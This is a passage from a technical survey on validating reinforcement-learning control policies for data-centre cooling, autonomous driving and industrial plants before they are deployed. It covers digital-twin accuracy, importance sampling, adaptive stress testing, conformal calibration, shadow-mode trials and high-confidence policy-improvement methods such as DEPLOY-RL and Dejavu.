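In the case study, a twin calibrated to a real data centre had reported average errors ranging from 0.5% for the returning water's temperature to 2.9% for the power of the chilled-water pumps. The case study doesn't report whether these errors were measured on data separate from the calibration data. It also gives no error for the air temperature at the server inlets, to which the 27 °C limit applies.

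The best policy used 4.09% less energy than the existing rules and never broke a limit, but both results come from the twin. The same twin was used to train, select and evaluate the policies, so none of these stages would have exposed an error in it that favoured the best policy. The policy saved energy partly by making the pumps work less, and the twin predicted pump power less accurately than any other quantity. A trial on the real cooling system would be needed to show whether the policy saves energy there too.

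The paper argues that the gap between twin and plant shrinks as data accumulate. This is reasonable for conditions the plant operates in, but more data from mild days will do little to improve the twin's accuracy in a heatwave.

Updating the twin can also build sensor errors into it. If the server hall's temperature sensor slowly drifts until it reads 1 °C low, calibration may wrongly raise the chillers' estimated effectiveness. The twin will then match the sensor's readings but predict safe temperatures for actions that overheat the hall. Engineers should limit how quickly parameters can change, check them against independent measurements such as electricity use, and repeat important safety tests after each substantial update.

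### What a successful demonstration can prove

The engineers David Alderson and John Doyle object more generally that a demonstration under idealised conditions proves little, because making a system work once in a controlled setting is much easier than making it work through all the disturbances it will meet in service. This objection applies to any simulated test, since the designers choose the disturbances. It also applies in part to the hardware trials. The satellite made 13 turns in the two main series, each in an experiment of at most 15 minutes, and the Darmstadt controller ran for three days in a research factory where the staff controlled the demand for heat.

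Validation can't remove this objection, since no finite set of measurements covers every condition, but it can answer narrower questions that matter to an operator. In the server hall, engineers could show that the simulator's error in air temperature never exceeded 0.7 °C over six held-out weeks, with loads of 30% to 80% and outdoor temperatures of 0 to 30 °C. They could then use that figure for the safety margin, but shouldn't rely on it outside those ranges. The evidence is stronger if they record the simulator's predictions before taking the measurements, because they then can't adjust the model to fit.

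Engineers can also test how wrong the simulator can be before the policy breaks the limit. Suppose measurements show that the real chillers lose at most 8% of their capacity between cleanings. If the policy still keeps the air below 27 °C when the simulated chillers lose 20%, engineers have reason to expect it to withstand the real loss. If it fails at 5%, it may break the limit on the real chillers even if it never did so in the standard simulator. These tests cover only the changes that someone thought to include, and changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, so engineers also need to search for conditions that make the policy fail.

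## Searching for failures in simulation

The simplest way to look for conditions that make a policy fail is to test it under randomly chosen ones. For the server hall, engineers would draw days at random from a model of the weather, the server load and equipment faults, simulate each day and count how often the air passed 27 °C. This works well when failures are common, but when they are rare, nearly every run is an ordinary day from which the engineers learn almost nothing.

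### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose each run fails with probability $P$, independently of the others. A single run counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, which has a variance of $P(1-P)$. The share of failures in $n$ runs has a variance of $P(1-P)/n$. Taking the square root gives the typical error of the estimate, and dividing by $P$ expresses that error relative to the true rate:

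$$\frac{1}{P}\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nP}}$$

The product $nP$ is the expected number of failures, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how many failures the engineers see. A typical error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about a million runs if the policy fails once in 10,000. The estimate is then within 10% of the truth only about two times in three, and raising this to 95% of the time takes 3.8 million runs. If each run simulates one day and takes ten seconds, a million runs take almost four months on one processor, and the engineers have to start again whenever they change the policy.

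Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure. A policy that fails once in 20,000 runs on average is within that limit but has a 78% chance of failing at least once during the test.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A single example can be enough to reveal a fault that engineers can repair, but deciding whether to approve the policy usually requires an estimate of how likely it is to fail.

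### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the simulation, then corrects the count. Let $p(x)$ be the realistic probability of conditions $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability with which the engineers choose to simulate them. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. A failure under conditions that the simulation makes 500 times too common counts as only 1/500 of a failure.

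Suppose an extreme heatwave affects one day in 1,000, and the policy fails on 10% of those days and on no others. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The engineers simulate 2,000 days and make half of them heatwave days, so they weight each failure by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. They should see about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. This estimate is typically off by about 10%, the same as for a million random runs.

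The saving depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. The estimate is correct on average only if $q$ gives nonzero probability to every condition in which the policy can fail. If the engineers never simulate a broken pump, the estimate leaves out failures caused by broken pumps. If they simulate it far too rarely, most test series will miss those failures and give a failure rate that is too low, while an occasional series will include one with an enormous weight. Reijsbergen warns in a thesis on simulating highly reliable systems that a badly chosen $q$ can even give the estimate infinite variance.

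*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used a version of this method that adapts $q$ as results come in. It tested a complete driving system, including the networks that interpret its sensor data, on a simulated highway. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than random testing. This gain was much smaller than in the heatwave example, where the engineers knew the cause in advance.

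### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures depend on a sequence of events that nobody would think to make more common. The server hall might overheat only if the load jumps just after the policy has switched off the second chiller, while a sensor reads slightly low. Adaptive stress testing looks for such sequences by training an adversary, a second learned controller that sets the disturbances. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the aim as

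$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E$$

Here $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $E$ is the set of failures. The adversary looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure.

At each five-minute step in the server hall simulation, the adversary would choose changes in load, weather and sensor error. The simulator would apply them, run the policy, and return the probability of those disturbances and whether the air had passed 27 °C. The adversary would earn a reward for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. Without the reward for likelihood, it could cause a failure by setting the outdoor temperature to 60 °C.

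Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failures but doesn't estimate the failure rate. If a hundred different failure sequences each have a probability of one in a million, the total rate is one in 10,000, but the search may return only one of them. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) estimates the rate by combining a learned adversary with importance sampling. This adversary has to cover several kinds of failure, while an ordinary one can converge on the kind that earns the most reward.

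The search also needs many runs, which takes a lot of computation in a detailed simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first found failures in a simulator that needs less computation, then used them to guide the search in a detailed one. This took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than starting the search there.

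If an adversary finds no failures, an engineer may conclude that a controller is safe when the adversary is just poor at finding them. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an ordinary learning algorithm controlled the eight vehicles closest to a simulated self-driving car, but never learned to make the car crash more often. After the researchers trained the same algorithm only on moments when a crash was possible, discarding 99.3% of the steps, it learned to cause crashes.

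### Testing self-driving cars with adversarial traffic

Feng and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate a crash rate. They built simulated traffic based on recorded human driving, then trained a network to decide when one of the surrounding vehicles should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The other vehicles drove normally. Because the software had the probability of each manoeuvre in both normal and adversarial traffic, it could weight each crash using the importance-sampling formula.

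In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway in each test. It crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million tests in normal traffic and 3 times per 1,000 in adversarial traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, took 190 million tests in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The researchers also ran 234 million tests in normal traffic to check the weighted results from adversarial traffic. The two sets of results agreed on the overall crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes.

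When the adversary network learned from traffic it was controlling, crashes became more frequent during training, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. Training on data from a fixed policy solved the problem. The researchers could detect the error because they had results from normal traffic for comparison, which most engineers would not have.

They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two empty test tracks, where it responded to simulated traffic. Estimating the crash rate took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that reaching the same precision in normal traffic would take 25 million and 21 million tests. No one could run millions of track tests to check these estimates. If the adversary had missed a type of crash, both the estimated rate and its error range could have been too low.

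In October 2026, members of the same group published a larger test of a newer version of Autoware. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran about 3,500 simulated laps of the University of Michigan's urban test track and estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. They had first checked that the simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, and real drivers had 3.00.

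They also tested 14 specific skills in prepared scenarios, and Autoware passed 6. It hit a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases. The laps of continuous traffic revealed faults that prepared scenarios could easily miss. On a small roundabout, the car sometimes got stuck while planning a path around another vehicle, but only when that vehicle was in a particular position relative to it. The group reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. The car also stopped at a green light for a vehicle approaching from the side, because its prediction software didn't account for the other vehicle's red light.

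Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects, so the crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them. They also say that simulating human behaviour realistically over long periods is an unsolved problem. Autoware is mainly a research platform, so its crash rate is weak evidence of how often commercial driverless taxis crash.

### Boundary search with a Gaussian process

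Boundary search looks for the line between conditions the policy can handle and those in which it fails. It uses a Gaussian process, as SafeOpt does, but it can try unsafe conditions freely because the failures happen in simulation. In the server hall, engineers might describe each day by its highest outdoor temperature and highest server load. After a few dozen runs, the Gaussian process predicts which combinations will overheat the hall.

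In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) choose three new runs in each round. One explores conditions where the model is uncertain, one refines the predicted failure boundary, and one samples from the predicted failure region. They choose all three partly by how likely the conditions are in operation.

The search needs to explore, because if it only follows the first boundary it finds, it can miss a second failure region. In an artificial test with two separate failure regions, refining the boundary alone produced an error of 94% in the estimated failure rate, while using all three kinds of run reduced the error to under 4%.

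Boundary search finds examples of failure, and it can also estimate a failure rate if engineers know how likely each condition is. They use the fitted model to predict the outcome across a fine grid of conditions, then add up the probabilities of those predicted to fail. Moss and colleagues applied this to a neural network that detects runways in camera images as an aircraft approaches to land. The network failed in 571 of 999 simulated approaches, a high share because the search concentrated on failures. The estimated failure rate in operation was only 0.58%, so random testing would have found about six failures in the same number of runs.

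The researchers stress that the 0.58% figure depends heavily on assumptions about which approach angles and distances are likely. They had no true rate to compare it with, and the search covered only two variables. Like SafeOpt, boundary search works best with few variables, so engineers have to reduce a day in the server hall to a few numbers. Two days with the same peak load and temperature can end differently if the load jumps at a bad moment on one of them. Adaptive stress testing is better suited to finding that kind of failure.

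### DEPLOY-RL

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, use boundary search to decide whether to approve a trained policy. Engineers first write a "deployment contract" that specifies the stress distribution, meaning the range of difficult conditions the policy must handle and how likely they are. The contract also sets the highest acceptable failure probability, here 5%, and names a conventional controller to use if the policy is not approved. The paper's distribution mixes 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions. For the papermaking plant, the stress consists of sensor noise, delays and drift.

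Each simulated run receives a score between 0 and 1 that combines the rate of limit violations, the severity of the worst outcomes and the time the plant takes to recover:

$$f = 1 - (0.5\,v + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,t)$$

A run fails if $f$ is below 0.8. A run with a violation rate $v$, tail risk $c$ and recovery time $t$ all equal to 0.2 would score exactly 0.8 and pass, despite a violation rate of 20%. This definition may suit a paper mill, where a violation can mean a batch of paper that is slightly too heavy, but it would not suit the server hall's 27 °C limit.

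The search begins with 50 runs and then selects each new condition $x$ by maximising

$$a(x) = -|\mu(x) - 0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

The first term favours conditions where the predicted score $\mu$ is close to the threshold of 0.8. The second favours uncertain predictions, and the third favours conditions that are common under the contract. The software rescales the first two terms to make them comparable. As the search continues, $\gamma$ rises from 0.5 towards 2.

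For example, suppose the predicted score is 0.80 in a rare condition with $w = 0.2$ and 0.85 in a common one with $w = 2$, and both predictions are equally uncertain. Without the third term, the search would choose the rare condition because its predicted score is exactly on the boundary. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the third term adds 1.0 for the common condition and only 0.1 for the rare one, so the search chooses the common condition, where a wrong prediction would affect the decision more.

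After the search, a small neural network called the certifier receives a summary of the results and estimates the risk $\hat{r}$ that the policy is unsafe. This estimate can be wrong, so the method adds a margin calculated by conformal calibration.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses past prediction errors to set a margin around a new prediction. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain that it works with any prediction model, although a bad model leads to margins too wide to be useful.

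Suppose a model predicts the hottest air temperature in the server hall each day. Engineers compare its predictions with measurements from nine days that they did not use to build the model. The errors, in order, are −0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 °C, where a positive number means the air was warmer than predicted. For tomorrow, the model predicts 25.8 °C. The engineers add the largest error, 0.7 °C, and get an upper bound of 26.5 °C.

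If tomorrow is the same kind of day as the other nine, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It has at most a one in ten chance of being the largest, so the bound holds with at least 90% probability. In general, for $n$ past errors and an accepted probability $\alpha$ that the bound fails, the margin is the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. With nine errors and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the ninth error, the largest.

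The argument requires the days to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Nine days in April and one in July would not meet this condition. The errors do not need to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The 90% is an average over all kinds of day, so the bound could fail more often on hot days and less often on mild ones.

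DEPLOY-RL applies the same idea to policies instead of days. Engineers simulate each policy from a calibration set under new conditions drawn from the contract, and label it unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of runs. A safe policy gets an error of 0, and an unsafe one gets $1 - \hat{r}$, so the error is large when the certifier rates an unsafe policy as safe. The margin $Q$ is the error at the position given above, with $\alpha = 0.1$.

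Imagine nine calibration policies, of which seven are safe. The certifier gave the two unsafe ones risks of 0.98 and 0.97, so their errors are 0.02 and 0.03, and $Q$ is 0.03. There are three possible outcomes for a new policy:

- If $\hat{r} + Q \le 0.05$, the method approves the policy. A policy with an estimated risk of 0.01 passes, because the total is 0.04.
- If $\hat{r} > 0.05$, the method rejects it. A policy with an estimated risk of 0.20 falls into this group.
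- Otherwise, the method abstains and the conventional controller runs the plant. This would happen with an estimated risk of 0.03, because 0.03 is below the limit but 0.06 is above it.

If the certifier had given one of the unsafe policies a risk of only 0.40, $Q$ would be 0.60 and the method could not approve any policy. With a larger calibration set, the method can still work despite some such errors. Jang and colleagues used 500 policies, so $Q$ was the 451st smallest error and the 49 largest did not affect it.

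### Results on two simulated plants

Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on a company's simulator of a papermaking plant and on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measurements and 21 types of disturbance. On average, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe (3.7% for the papermaking plant and 5.1% for the chemical plant). The average was 8.6% for the best competing gate in the main comparison, which relied on disagreement among several networks. DEPLOY-RL approved or rejected 88.6% of policies, leaving the rest undecided, compared with 79.8% for that gate.

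The search took 152 runs per policy, against 320 for the competing gate. A standard boundary search came closer in a second comparison, where the researchers adjusted every method to decide on 85% of policies. It ignored how common each condition was and had 7.2% false approvals after 185 runs, compared with 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL. Most of the saving in runs therefore seems to come from searching near the boundary, which earlier methods already did. Taking the contract into account made a larger difference to false approvals. Removing that part of DEPLOY-RL raised them to 8.2%, and removing the option to abstain raised them to 16.4%.

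### What the guarantee covers

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results may suggest. It limits the probability that a policy is both unsafe and approved to at most 10%, whereas the reported 4.4% is the share of approved policies that are unsafe. If engineers submit 1,000 policies and the method approves 200, of which 100 are unsafe, the guarantee holds even though half of the approved policies are unsafe, because those 100 are only 10% of all the policies submitted.

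Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show how large this difference can be. They used conformal prediction to pick promising molecules from a drug dataset in which only 3% were active. The predictions were right for 90% of all molecules, as guaranteed, but about 80% of the molecules selected as active were inactive. Their own method limits the expected share of wrong selections, which is closer to what an operator approving policies needs to know. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that such methods can be too cautious and miss good candidates, and proposes a less cautious alternative.

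The guarantee also assumes that the new policy is exchangeable with the calibration policies. Jang and colleagues trained about 500 of these, using 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starting points. Choosing the best of several trained policies is normal practice, but it breaks the assumption, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. If an engineer trains 50 policies and submits the one with the best simulated results, that policy is no longer a typical member of the group.

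An alternative is to judge each policy only on its own runs. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, do this for simulated landings. After each batch of random runs, they calculate the probability that the policy's true success rate is high enough, then approve the policy, reject it or continue testing. They point out that 10 successes in 10 landings and 200 in 200 give the same success rate but very different levels of confidence. If every success rate was equally likely before testing, the probability that the true rate is above 95% is 43% after 10 straight successes and over 99.99% after 200.

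Random testing needs relatively few runs when the failure limit is 5%. If a policy fails no more than three of 152 random runs under the contract, engineers can be 90% confident that its failure rate is below 5%, without training a certifier or comparing it with other policies. But a policy with a true failure rate of 2% would fail this test about a third of the time. DEPLOY-RL may approve more of these good policies, but the paper doesn't compare it with this test. It also requires many runs up front. Jang and colleagues consider the labels reliable with at least 500 runs each, so 500 calibration policies need at least 250,000 runs.

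DEPLOY-RL also doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. If each run represented a day in the server hall, a 5% limit on the failure rate would allow failures on about 18 days a year. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would require tens of thousands of random runs to label each calibration policy, unless engineers used importance sampling for the labels too.

The guarantee applies only to the simulator and the stress distribution in the contract. When the actual distribution differed from the contract's by 10%, false approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At 30%, they reached 19.4%, and repeated recalibration reduced them to 9.2%. These tests all took place in simulation, so they don't measure the effect of the sim-to-real gap. Recalibration also requires engineers to notice that conditions have changed and to determine the new conditions from plant measurements. Jang and colleagues recommend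 combining the method with checks on the simulator and a period in shadow mode.

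## Trials on the real system and the decision to hand over control

Engineers usually move a policy from simulation to the plant in steps. Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Opt*, describe a typical plan. Their benchmark simulates the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and they propose four phases for bringing a policy into service:

1. Engineers train the policy in simulation and build the guardrails that keep it within temperature and power limits.
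2. They test it on a small physical cooling system.
3. They run it in shadow mode in a real data centre.
4. They give it limited, supervised control of less critical equipment, then widen its control if the results are good.

All the results in the paper come from simulation, and the later phases are still a plan.

The second phase is a form of hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers run the policy with some real equipment and often simulate the rest. For the server hall, they could connect the building's real control computer and one real valve to a simulated hall. This can reveal faults that do not appear in a pure simulation, such as a setpoint sent in Fahrenheit, a message that arrives after the next decision, or a control computer that returns to its factory settings after a restart.

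A small physical system also lets engineers try policies that no operator would allow on the plant. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built one with 22 servers and one cooling unit to supplement their trials in a commercial data centre. They ran each control method for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of the competing learned controllers used little energy but let the air temperature exceed its limit, which the commercial operator would not have tolerated. However, a test with one cooling unit can't show how ten or eleven units interact in a full-sized room.

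### What shadow mode cannot show

In shadow mode, the baseline policy (the one in service and accepted as safe) keeps running the plant. The software records the actions of the candidate policy (the proposed replacement) but does not carry them out.

Shadow mode is a good way to find problems with data and software. The hotel system in *From Data to Valves* has run a learned policy in shadow mode on 104 heating and cooling units since 19 September 2026, without any risk to the guests' comfort. In the data from before the trial, the fans of the small room units were always on, but in live operation they were off 23% of the time. The policy's commands for those units also tended to jump between extremes. An energy meter needed repair, so the engineers couldn't yet calculate energy use.

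In shadow mode, the candidate never has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. Suppose the baseline policy is holding the server hall at 25 °C and the candidate proposes a water setpoint that is slightly too high. If the candidate were in control, the air would warm, and its next action might correct the error or make it worse. In shadow mode, the baseline's setpoint is the one applied, so the hall is still at 25 °C when the candidate gets its next reading five minutes later. A policy that would overheat the hall within an hour can therefore look sensible at every step.

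The software around the policy can also hide the policy's behaviour. In the hotel system, each command must be within 10 percentage points of the last one carried out, whichever controller issued that last command. If the old controller holds a valve at 50% and the candidate repeatedly outputs 90%, a shadow record of the limited commands would show 60% each time. If the candidate were in control, it could raise the valve to 90% in steps of 10 points.

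Shadow mode is least informative where the two policies disagree, which is where the candidate might be better or more dangerous. Engineers can only predict the effects of the candidate's action there, not measure them. The hotel system's rules therefore use a predicted violation rate as one condition for giving the policy control and a measured rate as the condition for taking it back.

Trials with limited control produce measurements from the real system. In the commercial data centre, the operator first let Zhan and colleagues control four of the cooling units in a room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The first four were in pairs on opposite sides of the room and directly affected two cold aisles and one hot aisle, so the team could see their effect. But the old PID controllers still ran the other units and could have compensated if the policy had provided too little cooling.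 Good results with four units are therefore only partial evidence about a policy that controls them all.

### How much a quiet record proves

Suppose the candidate has controlled the server hall for 3,000 hours, about four months, and the air has never passed 27 °C. If each hour has the same probability $p$ of a failure, independently of the others, the probability of $n$ hours without one is $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper bound on $p$ with 95% confidence, engineers look for the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

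$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a controller runs for $n$ hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$ per hour. For 3,000 failure-free hours, the bound is one failure per 1,000 hours, or almost nine per year of continuous operation. Lowering the bound to one failure a year would take about 26,000 failure-free hours, or three years. With one failure in $n$ hours, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

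The best-known use of this calculation concerns driverless cars. RAND Corporation researchers used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says a driverless car would have to drive that far to show with 95% confidence that it matches the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover the distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report behind the estimate, that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

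Both calculations assume independent trials, but hours in a server hall are not independent. If failures depend mainly on the weather, and each spell of weather lasts about five days, then 3,000 hours contain only 25 separate trials. The engineers could conclude only that the policy fails in fewer than about 11% of spells. If the four months ran from October to January, the record would contain no evidence about how the policy performs in a heatwave.

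The engineers must also decide in advance how long the trial will last. If they instead restart the count after every failure and approve the policy once it runs for 3,000 consecutive hours without one, a policy that fails once per 1,000 hours on average has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. With enough attempts, it will almost certainly be approved.

### Judging a candidate from the baseline's data

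A trial exposes the plant to a candidate policy that may be unsafe. Engineers can avoid this by estimating the candidate's performance from data gathered under the baseline policy. The calculation is a form of importance sampling, with the weights applied to actions instead of weather or faults.

Suppose that in some situation the baseline chooses a water setpoint of 8 °C with probability 0.8 and 9 °C with probability 0.2, while the candidate would choose each half the time. The air passes the limit after 2% of the 8 °C choices and 10% of the 9 °C choices. The engineers weight each recorded 8 °C choice by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each 9 °C choice by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted violation rate is

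$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.10 = 0.06$$

This is the rate the candidate would have had, although it never acted. The baseline's own rate was 3.6%.

This works only if the baseline varies its actions at random. The server hall's old rules always take the same action under the same conditions, so their record contains no evidence of what another action would have done. Engineers would first have to add small random changes to the setpoints, within the existing limits.

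Long records cause a further problem because the weights multiply from step to step. If each of the 288 decisions in a day has a weight of 1.05, the day has a weight of about 1.3 million, whereas a weight of 0.95 per decision gives the day a weight close to zero. A few days can therefore determine the whole estimate unless the two policies are very similar.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that uses weighted records to decide when to replace a policy. The user chooses a minimum level of performance and an accepted probability $\delta$ of approving a policy that falls below it. The algorithm picks a candidate using one fifth of the recorded runs, then tests it once on the rest. It approves the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its return is above the minimum, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.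 The split is necessary because testing two candidates on the same data, each with a 5% chance of error, could raise the total chance of error to 10%.

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the bound. One makes no assumptions about the distribution of the weighted returns, but it is very cautious. In a numerical test that allowed a 5% error rate, it made no errors in 100,000 trials. The other two, a t-test and a method that resamples the data, give tighter bounds but can exceed the chosen error rate. They tried the algorithm on two simple simulated tasks and on a digital marketing problem that used real data, and note that it tends to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning. *CSPI-MT* (2024) argues that such safety checks are often too strict, so they rarely find a policy that improves on the baseline.

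Repeated updates weaken the guarantee. The original paper gave a limit of $2\delta$ on the probability of accepting a bad policy over any number of rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With $\delta$ = 5%, there is no guarantee after 20 rounds because the limit reaches 100%.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes SPIBB, a more restrained algorithm that changes the baseline policy only where the record contains enough data. If the record has few examples of an action in some state, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It moves the remaining probability to the best of the well-tested actions. In the server hall, the new policy might change the setpoints on mild weekdays and copy the baseline in a heatwave. SPIBB guarantees that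 performance will probably fall no more than a chosen amount below the baseline's, but this does not guarantee that the hall will meet a separate temperature limit.

### Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess developed a method called Dejavu that tests policies trained in simulation and keeps one guarantee over an unlimited series of updates. The baseline policy $\pi$ runs the plant and produces trajectories, which are records of $H$ steps each. For each trajectory $\tau$, the software calculates the weighted cost of the candidate $\tilde\pi$:

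$$X(\tau) = \sum_{t<H} \gamma_c^t\, \min(\rho_{0:t},\, \rho_{\max})\, c_t, \qquad \rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i \le t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

The product $\rho_{0:t}$ is the weight built up by step $t$, and $\rho_{\max}$ is a cap that keeps a single trajectory from dominating the result. Capping can only lower the estimated cost, so it can make a candidate look safer than it is. (A similar cap is harmless in the 2015 method, which estimates rewards, because it makes the candidate look worse.)

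Costs after the last recorded step also need an allowance of $\gamma_c^H c_{\max}/(1-\gamma_c)$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, this is 5.5 for a one-day trajectory in the server hall, which alone exceeds a cost limit of 5. With two-day trajectories, the allowance falls to 0.3.

#### A bound that is valid at every sample size

To decide whether the weighted costs are low enough, Dejavu places imaginary bets. The software divides each $X$ by its largest possible value, which gives a number $Y$ between 0 and 1. It scales the cost limit, minus the allowance, in the same way to get a threshold $m$. Starting with a capital of $K_0 = 1$, it bets on each new trajectory that the candidate's cost is below the threshold:

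$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\bigl[1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\bigr]$$

The software sets the stake $\lambda_n$ before it sees the trajectory. A cost below $m$ increases the capital, and a cost above $m$ reduces it. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above $m$, the bets are at best fair, so the capital does not grow on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, by Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939. Dejavu approves the candidate if the capital reaches $1/\alpha$.

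Because the guarantee holds at every check, engineers can check the capital after each batch of data and stop as soon as the candidate passes, without the increase in false approvals that repeated checking normally causes. They can also stop early if the candidate seems unlikely to pass within the data budget, which may mean rejecting a good policy but can't lead them to approve a bad one.

The amount of data depends on two quantities. The slack is how far the candidate's average cost is below the limit, and the headroom is how far the largest possible weighted cost is above it. (Both take the allowance into account.) Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of trajectories needed for approval is at least

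$$2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} \times \frac{\text{headroom}}{\text{slack}}$$

In the experiments, the first test has $\alpha$ = 0.01875, so the capital must reach $1/\alpha \approx 53.3$. If the headroom is ten times the slack, the candidate needs at least $2 \times \ln(53.3) \times 10$, or about 80, trajectories.

The easiest case, a candidate with no cost, shows where this number comes from. Its ratio is 10 when $m$ is 1/11. The largest stake Dejavu allows is then 0.55, so each trajectory without cost multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.55/11 = 1.05. The capital reaches 53.3 after 82 such trajectories in a row. If the weighted costs vary a lot, a second bound applies, and the candidate may need many more.

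A ratio of 10 is optimistic for the server hall. With two-day trajectories, a cost limit of 5 and the cap used in the experiments (about 2.7), the ratio is at least 57. Even a perfect candidate would need about 450 trajectories, or two and a half years of operation.

#### Sharing the risk over future updates

Dejavu starts with a lifetime risk budget, 0.075 in the experiments, and releases it in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The shares shrink because allowing the same risk at every update would eventually exceed any total. The first share is 0.0375. Half of it goes to the first test, so $\alpha$ is 0.01875, and the other half is reserved for later tests in case the first candidate fails.

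| Test | Accepted probability of a false approval |
|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.0188 |
| Second candidate, if the first was refused | 0.0094 |
| Third candidate, if the first two were refused | 0.0031 |
| Second candidate, if the first was approved | 0.0271 |

After a refusal, the next candidate can use the trajectories already collected, but it must pass a stricter test. After an approval, the new policy becomes the baseline and has to generate new trajectories. The next test can also use the risk allowed for the test that just succeeded. This is valid because the guarantee concerns the probability of at least one false approval. If the approved policy is safe, that test caused no error, and its share of the allowed risk is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors don't add to the probability.

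A further 0.025 covers the chance that the original baseline was unsafe. The total probability that any policy ever put into service breaks the cost limit is at most 10%, provided the assumptions hold. The simulator's accuracy does not affect this figure. A poor simulator only produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass.

#### Results in three simulated environments

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. A two-legged running robot had to stay below a speed limit, a navigating robot had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones, and an agent had to cross a small grid while avoiding icy tiles. The paper's "production" environments were also simulations, but they differed from the training simulators in ways that made the latter too optimistic. For example, the motors of both robots were 10% to 30% stronger in production, and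 the navigating robot's commands took effect one step late.

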